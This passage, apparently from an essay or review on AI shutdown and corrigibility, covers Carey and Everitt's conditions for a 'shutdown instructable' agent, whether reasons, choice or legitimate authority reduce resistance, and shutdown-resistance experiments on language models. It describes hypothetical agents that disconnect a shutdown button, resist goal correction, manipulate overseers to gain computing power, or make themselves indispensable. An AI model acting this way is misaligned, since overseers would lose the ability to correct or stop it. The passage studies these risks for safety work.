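Training could also teach the agent to value pressing the shutdown button rather than being off, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing. Goldstein and Robinson accept that an agent that wants to be off may resist attempts to change that goal. People could therefore switch it off but might not be able to correct it.

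### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt start from the behaviour people want instead of the agent's motives. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It could manipulate her into staying, or open a new window when she tries to leave. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

1. *Obedience.* The agent always shuts down when someone asks it to, along with any other agents it has created.
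2. *Vigilance.* The agent makes sure that the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect continuing to be worse for her than shutdown.
3. *Caution.* Shutting the agent down at that point wouldn't leave the person worse off, on average, than a neutral starting level.

Caution prevents an agent from making itself indispensable. Suppose an incautious scheduling system deletes a hospital's paper records. Leaving the system on would now make the hospital 20 points worse off than if it had never installed it, but shutting it down would make the hospital 50 points worse off. A vigilant manager would leave it on, so the hospital would end up worse off even though the system would obey any order to shut down.

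Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three conditions won't leave the person worse off on average. Whenever she should expect continuing to be worse than shutdown, she asks the agent to shut down and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, and the caution condition guarantees that shutting down is harmless on average.

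The conditions rule out threats and deception that keep a person from asking for shutdown, but not every kind of manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. As long as the benefits outweighed the harm, a vigilant person would have no need to switch it off. An agent with an option bonus would have a reason to manipulate its overseer in this way, because doing so would gain it options.

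Shutdown instructability is a standard for agents, so it doesn't remove any source of resistance by itself. Its advantage is that people can check whether an agent meets it without knowing why the agent behaves as it does. But it requires constant supervision, and the agent has to judge what a vigilant person would do and what would harm her. An agent that misjudged either could fail the standard without resisting anything.

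### Reasons, choices and legitimate orders

People sometimes accept restrictions more readily if they hear the reasons, feel free to refuse, or think the person in charge has a right to decide. Whether any of these would make an artificial agent easier to correct depends on why it resists.

| Why the agent resists | Giving reasons | Offering a choice | Having a legitimate authority decide |
|---|---|---|---|
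| Option bonus | No effect | Helps only if it adds real options | No effect |
| Unfinished task | Helps if the task no longer matters | Helps if the agent can finish first | No effect |
| Doubt about whether shutdown is what people want | Helps if the reasons are evidence of harm | Little effect | Helps if the authority makes fewer mistakes |
| Reactance learned from human text | May help | May help | May help |

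An option bonus has no term for reasons or authority. Just telling people that they are free to refuse can make them more likely to comply. Telling the agent the same thing would have no effect if it was false, and the agent would refuse if it was true.

A coffee robot needs a different kind of choice. If the technician lets it deliver the cup before switching it off, it loses nothing by being shut down. This doesn't help in an emergency, when people may need to stop the task itself.

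The assistant in the off-switch game doesn't mind taking orders, but a person's legitimacy could still affect whether it defers to them. With the payoffs above, acting without asking is worth 2 points. Deferring to a trained technician who is wrong 5 per cent of the time is worth 5.5, and deferring to a careless passer-by who is wrong 45 per cent of the time is worth 1.5. The assistant would therefore defer to the technician and ignore the passer-by. It would be comparing only how often each of them is wrong, though an observer might think it respected the technician's authority.

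There is little evidence on whether giving reasons reduces resistance in today's language models. Thorstad says that resistance disappeared when Google DeepMind's researchers told models they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. He suggests that people should give their reasons when they ask a model to shut down. But the researchers added this reason to an instruction that the models already obeyed every time, so it couldn't have improved the result.

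A better test would start with the weaker instruction that Gemini followed 84 per cent of the time. Researchers could add a good reason to the instruction in some runs and an equally long but irrelevant sentence in others. If only the good reason increased compliance, that would be evidence that reasons matter. However, the model might have complied more because it had learned to respond as people do, or because it took the reason as evidence about what its users wanted.

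Even if reasons worked, developers might not want to depend on them. A model that shut down only after hearing a convincing reason could keep running while an operator was still working out what had gone wrong. Someone with no authority over the model might also persuade it to stay on.
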